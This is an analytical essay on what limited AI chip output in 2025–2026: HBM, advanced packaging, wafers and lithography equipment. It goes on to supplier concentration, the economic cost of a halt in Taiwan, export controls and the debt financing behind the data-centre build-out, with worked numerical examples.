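The industry can make 90,000 chips, and packaging is the constraint, so more memory or more logic wafers would not raise output. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, there is enough packaging for 180,000 chips, but output rises only 11 percent, to 100,000, because the memory runs out. If memory makers then expand by half, output rises another 20 percent, to 120,000, and logic wafers become the constraint.

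A new chip design can also change which part limits output, even if supply stays the same. Suppose each set of HBM in the table holds 288 gigabytes, as in a B300. The same memory would be enough for about 204,000 H200s, so it would no longer come close to limiting output.

The rule applies to each designer separately, so two components can be scarce at once. Suppose designer A has packaging for 40 chips and memory for 60, while designer B has packaging for 60 and memory for 40. Together they have enough of both for 100 chips, but they can make only 80 unless they trade. Trading memory is difficult because, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), each accelerator needs HBM that its designer has tested and certified for it. The note argues that by mid-2026 a place on Nvidia's list of certified suppliers mattered more to memory makers than extra capacity. Certification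 helps explain which company wins the orders, but it would limit the number of chips only if uncertified factories had spare HBM.

### Does heavy use prove a shortage?

Epoch AI infers from the high shares for CoWoS and HBM that these two components were the main bottleneck in 2025. The shares alone are weak evidence for this. Hardly anybody except AI chipmakers has a use for HBM, so they would buy nearly all of it whether or not it was scarce.

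Epoch AI makes the problem worse by measuring HBM supply as the memory that suppliers sold, rather than what their factories could have made. If demand for AI chips halved and the memory makers cut production to match, the four designers' share would stay near 100 percent even though the factories had plenty of spare capacity.

Some of the rise in 2025 also came from Chinese companies leaving the market. They had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. Purchases by buyers other than the four designers, plus any error in the estimates, fell from $2.65 billion of HBM in that quarter to $940 million in the next. The Chinese companies' departure raised the four designers' share, but it also left more memory for the designers to buy.

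Stockpiling also affects the last quarter of 2025. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, Nvidia bought about $1 billion of HBM that quarter, roughly 9 percent of world supply, that it had not yet put into chips. Without it, the four designers' share would have been about 88 percent instead of 97. A company may stockpile because it expects a shortage, so the unused memory does not show that supply was ample, but that memory cannot have been limiting production at the time.

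The CoWoS figures are better evidence because they compare use with estimated capacity. The fall in use from 99 to 84 percent of capacity suggests that packaging became less scarce on average. But while stocks of the older kind of CoWoS built up in mid-2025, supply of the newer kind that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need remained tight.

AI's low share of the world's advanced wafer supply can also mislead, because phone, computer and networking chips used most of the rest and left little idle capacity. Epoch AI calls wafers a "softer constraint" because AI companies can outbid other customers. It also counts N3 and N5 together. AI used about 380,000 wafers in 2025, which was 10 percent of the combined supply but would have been 27 percent of the N3 supply. As Nvidia and others move to N3, they will have to take far more capacity from Apple and other buyers than the combined figure suggests.

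Buyers' behaviour is a better test than the shares of which input limits output. When an input is the limit, buyers order more of it than they can get, pay well above what it costs to make, redesign products to need less of it and help suppliers expand. HBM showed some of these signs by May 2026. All three makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI cites reports that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines in them. Epoch AI's conclusion about memory therefore looks right.

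### Memory in 2026

Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK Hynix's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 rose 328 percent in a year and its operating profit 632 percent, for a profit margin of 80 percent. These figures imply that its costs rose only about 60 percent, so higher prices, including a shift towards more expensive products, must explain most of the revenue growth. If SK Hynix had sold 60 percent more memory, its average price would have risen about 2.7-fold. The figures cover ordinary memory and storage as well as HBM, so they do not show the price of HBM alone.

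SK Hynix's managers told analysts in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). The managers said production of HBM and DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, was effectively sold out through 2029, and they expected the shortage to last until 2030.

Sellers have reasons to describe demand as strong, and customers may inflate their requests in a shortage. "Sold out" also includes orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover just over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. But these contracts require deposits, which makes it expensive for customers to order more than they need.

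Changes to chip designs are more convincing evidence, because designers would not accept a lower specification without a reason. Some customers are switching from HBM stacks with 12 layers to stacks with eight, so the same number of memory layers makes 1.5 times as many stacks. SK Hynix's managers said these customers wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply. In the numerical example, this switch reduces the HBM needed per chip. Newer layers hold more data, which makes up for much of the capacity lost per stack.

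New factories will increase memory supply only gradually. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that SK Hynix plans to spend much more in 2027, but will open the clean rooms in its new buildings in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This protects the company from a glut, but it also makes the buildings themselves a poor guide to future supply. HBM also takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory, so a factory can produce less memory overall when more of its output is HBM.

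### Packaging and wafers in 2026

Packaging became less scarce in 2026 but still limited production. TechSoda cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent early in the year to 10 percent by the end, as capacity reached 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI assumed only 90,000 to 110,000. But on TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers, which suggests that wafers were not the only constraint for at least some customers.

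On TSMC's January earnings call, Wei described wafers as the main constraint. He said cloud companies had told him that they arranged their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. He expected TSMC's record spending in 2026 to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with significant relief in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC is relying on higher productivity and on converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers.

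张 reports that by October, TSMC had added another N3 factory in Taiwan to its plans, with production due in the first half of 2028. Other N3 factories are due to start in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for N2, the generation after N3, in 2027. AI agents add to the pressure because they need more conventional processors alongside the AI chips, and TSMC makes most of those processors on the same advanced lines.

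TSMC's revenue suggests that AI companies are getting the extra wafers. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from high-performance computing rose roughly 70 to 80 percent, while smartphone revenue barely changed. High-performance computing includes more than AI chips, and revenue depends on prices as well as wafer volume. Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's description of wafers as a softer constraint.

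The evidence of a bottleneck in 2026 is strongest for memory, because buyers have been paying extreme prices and redesigning chips around the shortage. But these statements don't identify a single bottleneck for the whole year. Packaging and N3 wafers were also limiting some customers, so relieving the memory shortage alone would probably have raised output only until one of these ran out.

### The machines behind all three shortages

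Making more wafers and more memory requires chipmaking equipment, which was also in short supply by mid-2026. At TSMC's annual meeting in June, Wei said the company could not get enough equipment for advanced chips, and that equipment makers blamed shortages at their own suppliers. He added that supply "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, sounded less worried in July. He did not foresee bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that equipment was tight but again pointed to early planning. The two views are compatible if TSMC has reserved enough machines for its current plans but would struggle to get more at short notice. Smaller chipmakers may be in a worse position.

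ASML's plans allow for about a third more EUV machines in 2027 than in 2026, much slower growth than in AI chip sales. This limits how quickly the whole industry can expand. Chipmakers can get more from machines they already own, so wafer output doesn't have to match deliveries exactly. In July, ASML announced a further expansion for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's call.

A shortage of machines in 2026 would mainly hold back factories due to open in 2027 or 2028. Memory makers and TSMC also compete for the same EUV machines, so a machine that helps relieve the HBM shortage can't help relieve the wafer shortage. A shortage of EUV machines can therefore limit both HBM and wafer output.

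### What the shortage costs phone and computer buyers

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, so a memory maker that expands HBM production has less capacity for the DRAM in phones and computers. AI companies can bear the resulting prices more easily than phone and computer makers can. Buyers paid around $190 billion for the AI chips sold in 2025, or about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, and the HBM in those chips cost about $32 billion. If the price of HBM doubled and chip designers passed on the entire increase, AI chips would cost about 17 percent more. The total cost of a data centre would rise by a smaller percentage, because chips are only part of it.

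Makers of cheap consumer devices have fewer options. In January 2026, Wei expected "very minimal" growth in the number of phones and computers sold that year because of memory prices. In June he suggested that computer makers might install less memory and lower other specifications. In October, TSMC still described price-sensitive consumer markets as under pressure and was planning cautiously for 2027.

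TSMC's sales are a poor measure of the damage, because the company mostly makes chips for expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices. Its smartphone revenue rose 10 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, even as it warned about the consumer market. Sales of the cheapest devices are probably hurt most, and many of those devices use older chips that TSMC does not make on its newest lines. Lower sales of these devices would free some DRAM capacity for AI but few of the N3 wafers that AI chips need.

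## Supplier concentration and the loss of a single source

AI companies had fewer chips than they wanted in 2026 because of shortages, but losing a supplier that nobody can replace could leave them with hardly any new chips. To study this risk, researchers represent the supply chain as a network, in which each company is a node and links run from suppliers to customers. When one node fails, the loss spreads to its direct customers and then to theirs.

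A model's estimate of the loss depends on how it assumes a shortage of one input affects output. Logic wafers make up only about 4 percent of what buyers pay for AI chips. Suppose half of these wafers disappear. If losses spread in proportion to an input's share of cost, AI chip output falls by about 2 percent. If wafers are the binding constraint, output falls by half. Over a few months, the larger figure is far more realistic.

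Evidence from real disasters is consistent with this. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input was specialised and hard to replace.

### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu compares the steps of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, using data as of July 2026. The index is the sum of squared market shares:

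index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

For HBM, the largest supplier has about 57 percent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the squared shares sum to 0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21² = 0.4174, which matches Akimitsu's value of 4,174 on the index's 10,000-point scale. Dividing 10,000 by 4,174 gives 2.4, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
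|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, is above 1,800. When a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu counts them towards the size of the market but does not square their combined share, so the index is a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, because one company's 90 percent share already gives an index of 8,100. If a single company held the other 10 percent, the index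 would be 8,200. Akimitsu labels each figure by reliability, from official counts to rough substitutes.

How the market is defined matters more. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92 percent, while Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts its share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62 percent. Those shares alone contribute 8,464 and 3,844 points, respectively, to a concentration index calculated by country. Grouping HBM suppliers by home country raises the HBM index to about 6,600, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean.

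Akimitsu also separates the threat of high prices from the threat of losing an input altogether. A small price rise passes through in proportion to the input's share of cost:

percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost. But a factory that needs gallium has to stop if it cannot get any. Akimitsu's general conclusion is that upstream prices matter little, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an exception because it is a much larger part of the cost.

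### What governments can change

According to Akimitsu, competition law can do little about the most concentrated steps because they are under foreign or state control, so the remaining tools are export controls and industrial policy. Akimitsu also argues that much of the concentration in minerals comes from past investment rather than geology. For graphite, the concentration index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for production and 8,649 for processing.

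Gallium should be among the easier dependencies to reduce. Producers recover it as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of its gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so Akimitsu recommends guaranteed purchases or minimum prices to protect new producers. For materials such as tungsten, where new supply would take longer and substitutes work poorly, the paper recommends stockpiles.

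This argument is convincing for gallium but applies poorly to chips. A recovery unit can be added to an existing alumina plant, whereas a second supplier of EUV machines would have to reproduce decades of ASML's work. Gallium and EUV lithography have almost the same concentration index, but replacing the supplier would take much longer for EUV.

The index also doesn't measure how likely a failure is. Suppose two companies are each the only supplier of a part, so both markets score 10,000. One has a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that would stop production for three years. The other has a 20 percent chance each year of a month-long strike. On average, the first company would lose about 11 days of production a year and the second about 6. The effects on customers differ far more than these averages do. Customers with two months of stock would get through every strike, but a fire would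 leave them without the part for almost three years.

### Forecasting how trouble spreads

Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, tried to predict how trouble at one company affects another's accounts. Their network contains 15,186 companies and 89 countries, with 33,725 links for supply, purchases, ownership and headquarters. They combined quarterly accounts from 2010 to 2024 with news events, trade figures and records of about 8,600 disasters.

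For each quarter, the model summarises a company's finances and the conditions around it, then adjusts the summary to account for linked companies. Each type of link has its own weight, so trouble at a supplier can have a different effect from trouble at a customer. A further step accounts for the previous quarter's condition of companies two links away. The model then processes each company's history in overlapping blocks of eight quarters and predicts the change in revenue, inventory and profitability.

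Hur and Samtani trained the model on the first 48 quarters, used six more to tune it, and tested it on the last six, from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The test covered 116 semiconductor firms with complete records and at least two suppliers and two customers in the network. They compared the model with 13 others, including linear regression, neural networks that process each company separately, and simpler network models.

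| Forecast | Error of their model | Error of the best rival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, one quarter ahead | $173.8M | $227.5M | 23.6% |
| Revenue, two quarters ahead | $282.1M | $295.2M | 4.4% |
| Inventory, one quarter ahead | $162.8M | $172.4M | 5.6% |
| Inventory, two quarters ahead | $201.5M | $218.3M | 7.7% |
| Profitability, one quarter ahead | 4.7% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| Profitability, two quarters ahead | 6.9% | 8.4% | 17.9% |

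The best competing model for revenue one quarter ahead also used blocks of eight quarters but had no network, so information about suppliers and customers seems to help. But adding a simpler network to that model raised its error to $246.2 million, so the benefit depends on how the information is used. Hur and Samtani's model also combines its data sources in a new way, and they did not test how much of the gain comes from that.

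Delays are the main reason to look beyond direct suppliers. A company can report healthy results before trouble two links away in the supply chain reaches it. A forecast one or two quarters ahead gives its customers time to test another supplier or extend credit to a weak one, but not to build a factory. If delayed effects are important, the network should improve forecasts more at the longer horizon. The results for profitability and inventory fit this, but the advantage for revenue almost disappears there.

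Hur and Samtani also ran each model only once, without significance tests, and did not compare the models with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. Measuring errors in dollars gives large companies most of the weight. An average gap of $54 million across 116 firms adds up to $6.2 billion a quarter, and a few of the largest firms could account for much of it.

None of this tests the model on a catastrophe. Its data include the 2011 Japanese earthquake and the pandemic, but no quarter in which Taiwan's fabs stopped. In ordinary quarters companies use up stocks, postpone orders or switch suppliers, and the links the model learns reflect these adjustments. A long halt would exhaust those options. Hur and Samtani also limit extreme predictions and bias the model towards forecasting no change, which is sensible for ordinary quarters but makes it worse at predicting a collapse. The model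 takes a weighted average of information from all of a company's neighbours, so healthy suppliers can offset a failed one in the average, even though their condition hardly matters when the only source of an essential part disappears.

### How likely is a halt in Taiwan?

Forecasts for Taiwan rest on judgement, since there is no earlier case to learn from. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. China's anti-corruption campaign had delayed its military preparations, and Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expected the danger to grow from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won again.

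Earlier public forecasts gave numbers:

| Event | Probability | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion by 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | 20% | Polymarket, April 2026 |
| Full blockade before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full blockade before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

The Metaculus figure for an invasion comes from 886 forecasters who answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), but only 90 people had forecast a blockade. The Polymarket odds appear in the Financial Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* (2026).

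A 40 percent chance over about four years works out to 12 percent a year. Bloomberg Economics, by contrast, considers a total blockade unlikely, because it could escalate into war without giving China control of the island. The forecasters may also have counted short blockades. The invasion figures predate the October report, which is a reason to lower them for 2027 but not for later years.

An earthquake or an energy shortage could also cause a halt. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, after war began in Iran, cut off supplies of oil, gas and industrial chemicals, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Oxford Economics warned that lasting power shortages would eventually reduce chip factories' output, although governments can protect the factories at first. Epoch AI expected little effect on the growth of compute unless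 the war escalated dramatically. AI chip sales kept growing into the third quarter, so its forecast has held up so far.

### What a halt would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. A blockade would reduce output by 5.3 percent. The estimates start from the loss of 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of its less advanced chips. Bloomberg assumes that industries using these chips cut output by about the same proportion, then uses input–output tables to estimate the effect on their suppliers. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting older chips, trade between China and the United States ends, and fighting disrupts shipping. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent.

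The war and blockade scenarios both last a year, mainly to make them comparable with other studies. That may be too pessimistic, since Bloomberg Economics thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year. Other choices make the estimates too low. The model leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than the financial shock it includes. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost over 15 percent of world output.

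Vision of Humanity reports a similar figure for a war, $10 trillion, but only $2.7 trillion for a blockade, less than half of what Bloomberg Economics' percentage implies. According to Finviz's account of a report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022, a blockade could reduce American output by 11 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in Bloomberg Economics' scenario. Rhodium Group counts economic activity at risk rather than lost output, so its totals are not comparable with the others. Because the blockade estimates differ so much, the agreement on war gives only limited confidence in the war figures.

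The length of the outage depends mostly on whether the factories survive. Bloomberg Economics expects exports to take months to restart after a blockade if the fabs have stood idle. Destroyed fabs would take roughly three to five years to replace, based on how long TSMC usually takes to build a fab and bring it to full output. A Taiwanese researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware similarly said that one missile on a key site in Hsinchu could prevent the sale of new iPhones for three years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a wider range, from 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC to about 15 years of chip production at the level of the early 2000s. The 15-year figure seems hard to justify if ASML and the chipmakers outside Taiwan survive.

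### What would happen to AI compute

These economic studies do not estimate the effect on AI compute, but their figures help to narrow it down. A loss of 62 percent is probably too low for AI chips, because much of the remaining capacity belongs to other manufacturers, such as Samsung and Intel, and a chip designed for TSMC's process cannot simply move to theirs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the logic chips used for AI at around 90 percent. It adds that most of these chips come from a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Other manufacturers would have little spare capacity, since CNAS (2026), an American think tank, found that chip manufacturing capacity was already the main bottleneck. The initial loss of new AI chips would therefore be between 62 and 90 percent, and probably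 closer to 90.

Deliveries would also stop sooner than if only a fab were lost. Most of TSMC's advanced packaging is in Taiwan too, so many wafers that had already left the fab would be stranded there.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. The West would plausibly lose more chips, but it would start far ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even at a tenth of its output, Nvidia would still make more than twice as much as Huawei.

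### Export controls as a milder loss of access

Export controls take chips or materials away from some buyers while the factories keep working. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule on AI chips came into force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as American-owned. BIS (2026), the US agency behind the rule, says the rule should stop companies from renting chips abroad to get around limits on physical shipments.

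The rule may delay data centres in those five countries, but it should have little effect on the world's total compute while other buyers are waiting for the same chips. The rule's targets could lose much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Some chips also get past the controls. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

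China has its own controls on materials. In 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that the suspension would continue only until 27 January 2027. The separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A two-month extension gives buyers little certainty and good reason to build up stocks.

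The ban was in force for most of 2025, and the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. AI compute still grew rapidly that year. The ban applied only to the United States, while most AI chips come from Taiwan, so it doesn't show what would happen if every country lost Chinese gallium. But it did restrict one of the most concentrated inputs on Akimitsu's list without visibly slowing the growth of compute.

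### Can new plants reduce the danger?

TSMC's first Arizona plant has been producing wafers on N4, a version of its N5 process, since late 2024. The Monexus (2026) cites reports that their quality matches that of wafers from Taiwan. TSMC's N3 plants in Arizona and Japan are due to follow in 2027 and 2028. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government offered another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Europe will contribute less to AI because TSMC designed its Dresden plant for older chips used in cars and industry.

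Suppose TSMC makes 90 percent of its AI wafers in Taiwan and 10 percent in Arizona, then shifts to 70 and 30 percent. The concentration index by country falls from 8,200 to 5,800. The index by company stays at 10,000, and the shift offers no protection against a failure of TSMC itself. If production in Taiwan stopped, three times as many wafers would remain as under the original split, but they would still need packaging to become AI chips. If only 10 percent of packaging were outside Taiwan, output would still fall by 90 percent.

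American production would add little to the price of an AI chip, although higher costs are a common objection to it. Even if wafers from Arizona cost 30 percent more, the chip's price would rise by only about 1 percent, because wafers make up such a small part of that price. A bigger problem is that new fabs reach full output slowly. The N3 plants will therefore provide most of their protection from 2029 onwards, while American officials expect the danger to grow from 2028.

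New plants might also change how likely a conflict is. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that supply-chain chokepoints deter a war over Taiwan. If so, reducing the world's dependence on the island would weaken that deterrent. The Financial Times column argues that export controls have encouraged China to build its own chip supply and may have reduced the harm China would suffer from disrupting the one that serves the United States. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI, they might look for ways to slow it down, and dependence on Taiwan would then make the island a more attractive target.

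If new plants halved the damage from a halt but made a halt twice as likely, the expected loss would stay the same. An increase that large seems improbable. The American officials who discussed China's timing pointed to military readiness and elections, not to chips.

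## Borrowed money and the 2026 data-centre build-out

A halt in Taiwan's chip supply would leave AI companies with money to spend and few chips to buy. Buyers could also be unable to pay for chips that factories are ready to deliver. GATE and Dean's forecast both leave out lenders, who became important in 2026, when the largest chip buyers began spending more cash than they took in.

TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to raise their capital spending by 106 percent in 2026, to $957 billion. It forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings projects that six American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) will spend over $1.3 trillion in 2027. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026) describes this as almost three times the 2025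 figure.

S&P also expects the six companies' combined free operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in minus capital spending, to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The companies will therefore need outside funding to cover the shortfall.

### Who pays for the chips

Each source of money leaves the company with a different obligation if AI earns less than it hoped:

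| Source | What the funder receives | If AI earns too little |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from older businesses | – | The company can stop spending |
| New shares | Part of the company | The share price falls, but no payment is due |
| Bonds | Interest and repayment on fixed dates | The company pays from its other businesses |
| Leases | Rent | The tenant pays until the lease lets it leave |
| Chip-backed loans | Instalments, with a claim on the chips | The lender takes chips that have lost value |

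Advertising, online shopping and business software still pay for much of the build-out. Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow over the year to September was −$42.4 billion. That shortfall is about a fifth of the planned spending, so Amazon's own cash covers most of the spending. To fund the rest, Amazon launched a bond sale of up to $25 billion in July and issued its first bonds in pounds in September. By early November it had also announced a financing arrangement of up to $80 billion, secured by the hardware it buys.

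Many data centres belong to separate companies that borrow the money to build them and rent them to a hyperscaler. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes one example, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds run by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A company called Beignet raised about $27 billion of debt, around 90 percent of the project's value. Meta's leases can run to 2049, but Meta may leave every four years. If it does, the venture sells the site, and Meta makes up the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. The project has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 due on the debt, so an 11 percent drop in cash would use up the margin.

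Much of the lending is private credit, meaning loans that come from investment funds and insurers and do not trade on public markets. These lenders also finance "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The best-known neocloud, CoreWeave, borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 from funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and others.

Leases and guarantees mostly stay off a company's balance sheet. The US Federal Reserve examined them closely for the first time in November 2026, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At seven large technology companies, the Fed found over $1 trillion in signed leases that had not yet started and another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The same companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion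 by the end of the year.

The $3 trillion is a maximum and overstates the burden, because it counts a dollar due in 15 years the same as a dollar due today. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, although its present value at 7 percent interest is $9.1 billion. Most guarantees will also cost less than their maximum, and some will cost nothing. But the total probably misses other obligations. Mark Habib of S&P said financing tied to data centres and smaller AI firms may create obligations that even the agency doesn't capture, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

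### What a $10 billion loan costs

Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over n years at interest rate r:

yearly payment = $10 billion × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

| Years to repay | Payment at 7% | Payment at 15% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.81B | $4.38B | 15% |
| 4 | $2.95B | $3.50B | 19% |
| 5 | $2.44B | $2.98B | 22% |
| 6 | $2.10B | $2.64B | 26% |

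Over five years, the higher rate adds 22 percent to the payment. Repaying in four years instead of five at 7 percent adds 21 percent. The useful life of a chip therefore matters about as much to the borrower as whether lenders consider the borrower safe or distressed. If the loan runs for five years but customers no longer want the chips after four, the borrower has to find the last $2.44 billion elsewhere.

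Whether the neocloud can make its loan payments depends on what each chip earns. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers, so the loan buys 250,000 chips. Each chip brings in $16,000 a year and costs $4,000 a year to power, house and maintain.

| Yearly revenue per chip | Cash left for the lender | Cash per $1 due at 7% | Cash per $1 due at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $3.0B | $1.23 | $1.01 |
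| $14,400 | $2.6B | $1.07 | $0.87 |
| $12,800 | $2.2B | $0.90 | $0.74 |

At 15 percent, the original revenue barely covers the loan payments, and a 10 percent drop in revenue makes them unaffordable. At 7 percent, the neocloud can still make the payments after a 10 percent drop but not after a 20 percent drop. Unrented servers have the same effect as lower prices, since renting out only nine tenths of the chips also cuts revenue by 10 percent.

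These figures assume that a chip earns the same amount every year, which is optimistic. If rents fell as fast as the cost of computation, which halves about every 2.5 years, they would drop by 24 percent a year. The cash left over would then total $7.4 billion in five years, too little to repay the $10 billion even before interest. So far, the shortage has protected owners by pushing rents up. A lender who expects the shortage to end before the loan does should ask for faster repayment or a guarantee from a richer party.

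### Suppliers that fund their customers

That guarantee often comes from the company that sold the chips, or from a cloud company with a stake in the customer:

| Funder | Customer | Support | What the funder sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Guarantee of up to $105 billion in leases at an Ohio site | Chips |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Promise to buy unsold computing capacity until 2032 | Chips |
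| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27 percent ownership | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Investment of billions of dollars | Cloud computing, over $100 billion in ten years |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | Investment | Google's own AI chips |
| Alphabet | Fluidstack | Backing for part of its lease payments | – |

The Ohio guarantee appears in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). An energy company owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank is paying for the site, OpenAI will rent it and Nvidia will supply the chips. In the last case, Fluidstack rents computing capacity from the data-centre operator TeraWulf, and Alphabet received TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

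Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because some of the money returns to where it started. For example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before and owns shares in the developer. If the developer later earns money from its own customers, those shares may be worth more than $10 billion. If it fails, the shares lose their value and the loss wipes out the chipmaker's profit.

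A supplier has sensible reasons to do this. Nvidia knows better than a bank what a used chip is worth and who might want it, and its guarantee helps a young company borrow more cheaply. But circular financing makes demand harder to judge from outside. It also means that chip designers and hyperscalers could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest, as the Fed notes in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026).

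### How one missed payment would spread

In the earlier example of a $10 billion loan at 7 percent, one AI developer might rent all 250,000 chips. If the developer runs out of money after two years and stops paying rent, the neocloud would still owe $6.4 billion.

1. The neocloud loses $4 billion of yearly revenue and misses its next instalment.
2. The lender takes the chips and sells them. Other owners are selling too, so they fetch only $3 billion.
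3. The chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips would be worth at least $5 billion, so it pays the lender $2 billion. The lender still loses $1.4 billion.
4. The chipmaker writes off its shares in the developer. It also loses the neocloud's next order.
5. The lender demands higher rates from other neoclouds, including those whose customers pay on time. Some of them cancel orders, which hurts the chipmaker again.

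Finance specialists call the problem in the third step wrong-way risk. The guarantee comes due when the guarantor's own business is getting worse, which is when the guarantor is least able to pay. One company may also have guaranteed many such loans, each of which looks safe on its own.

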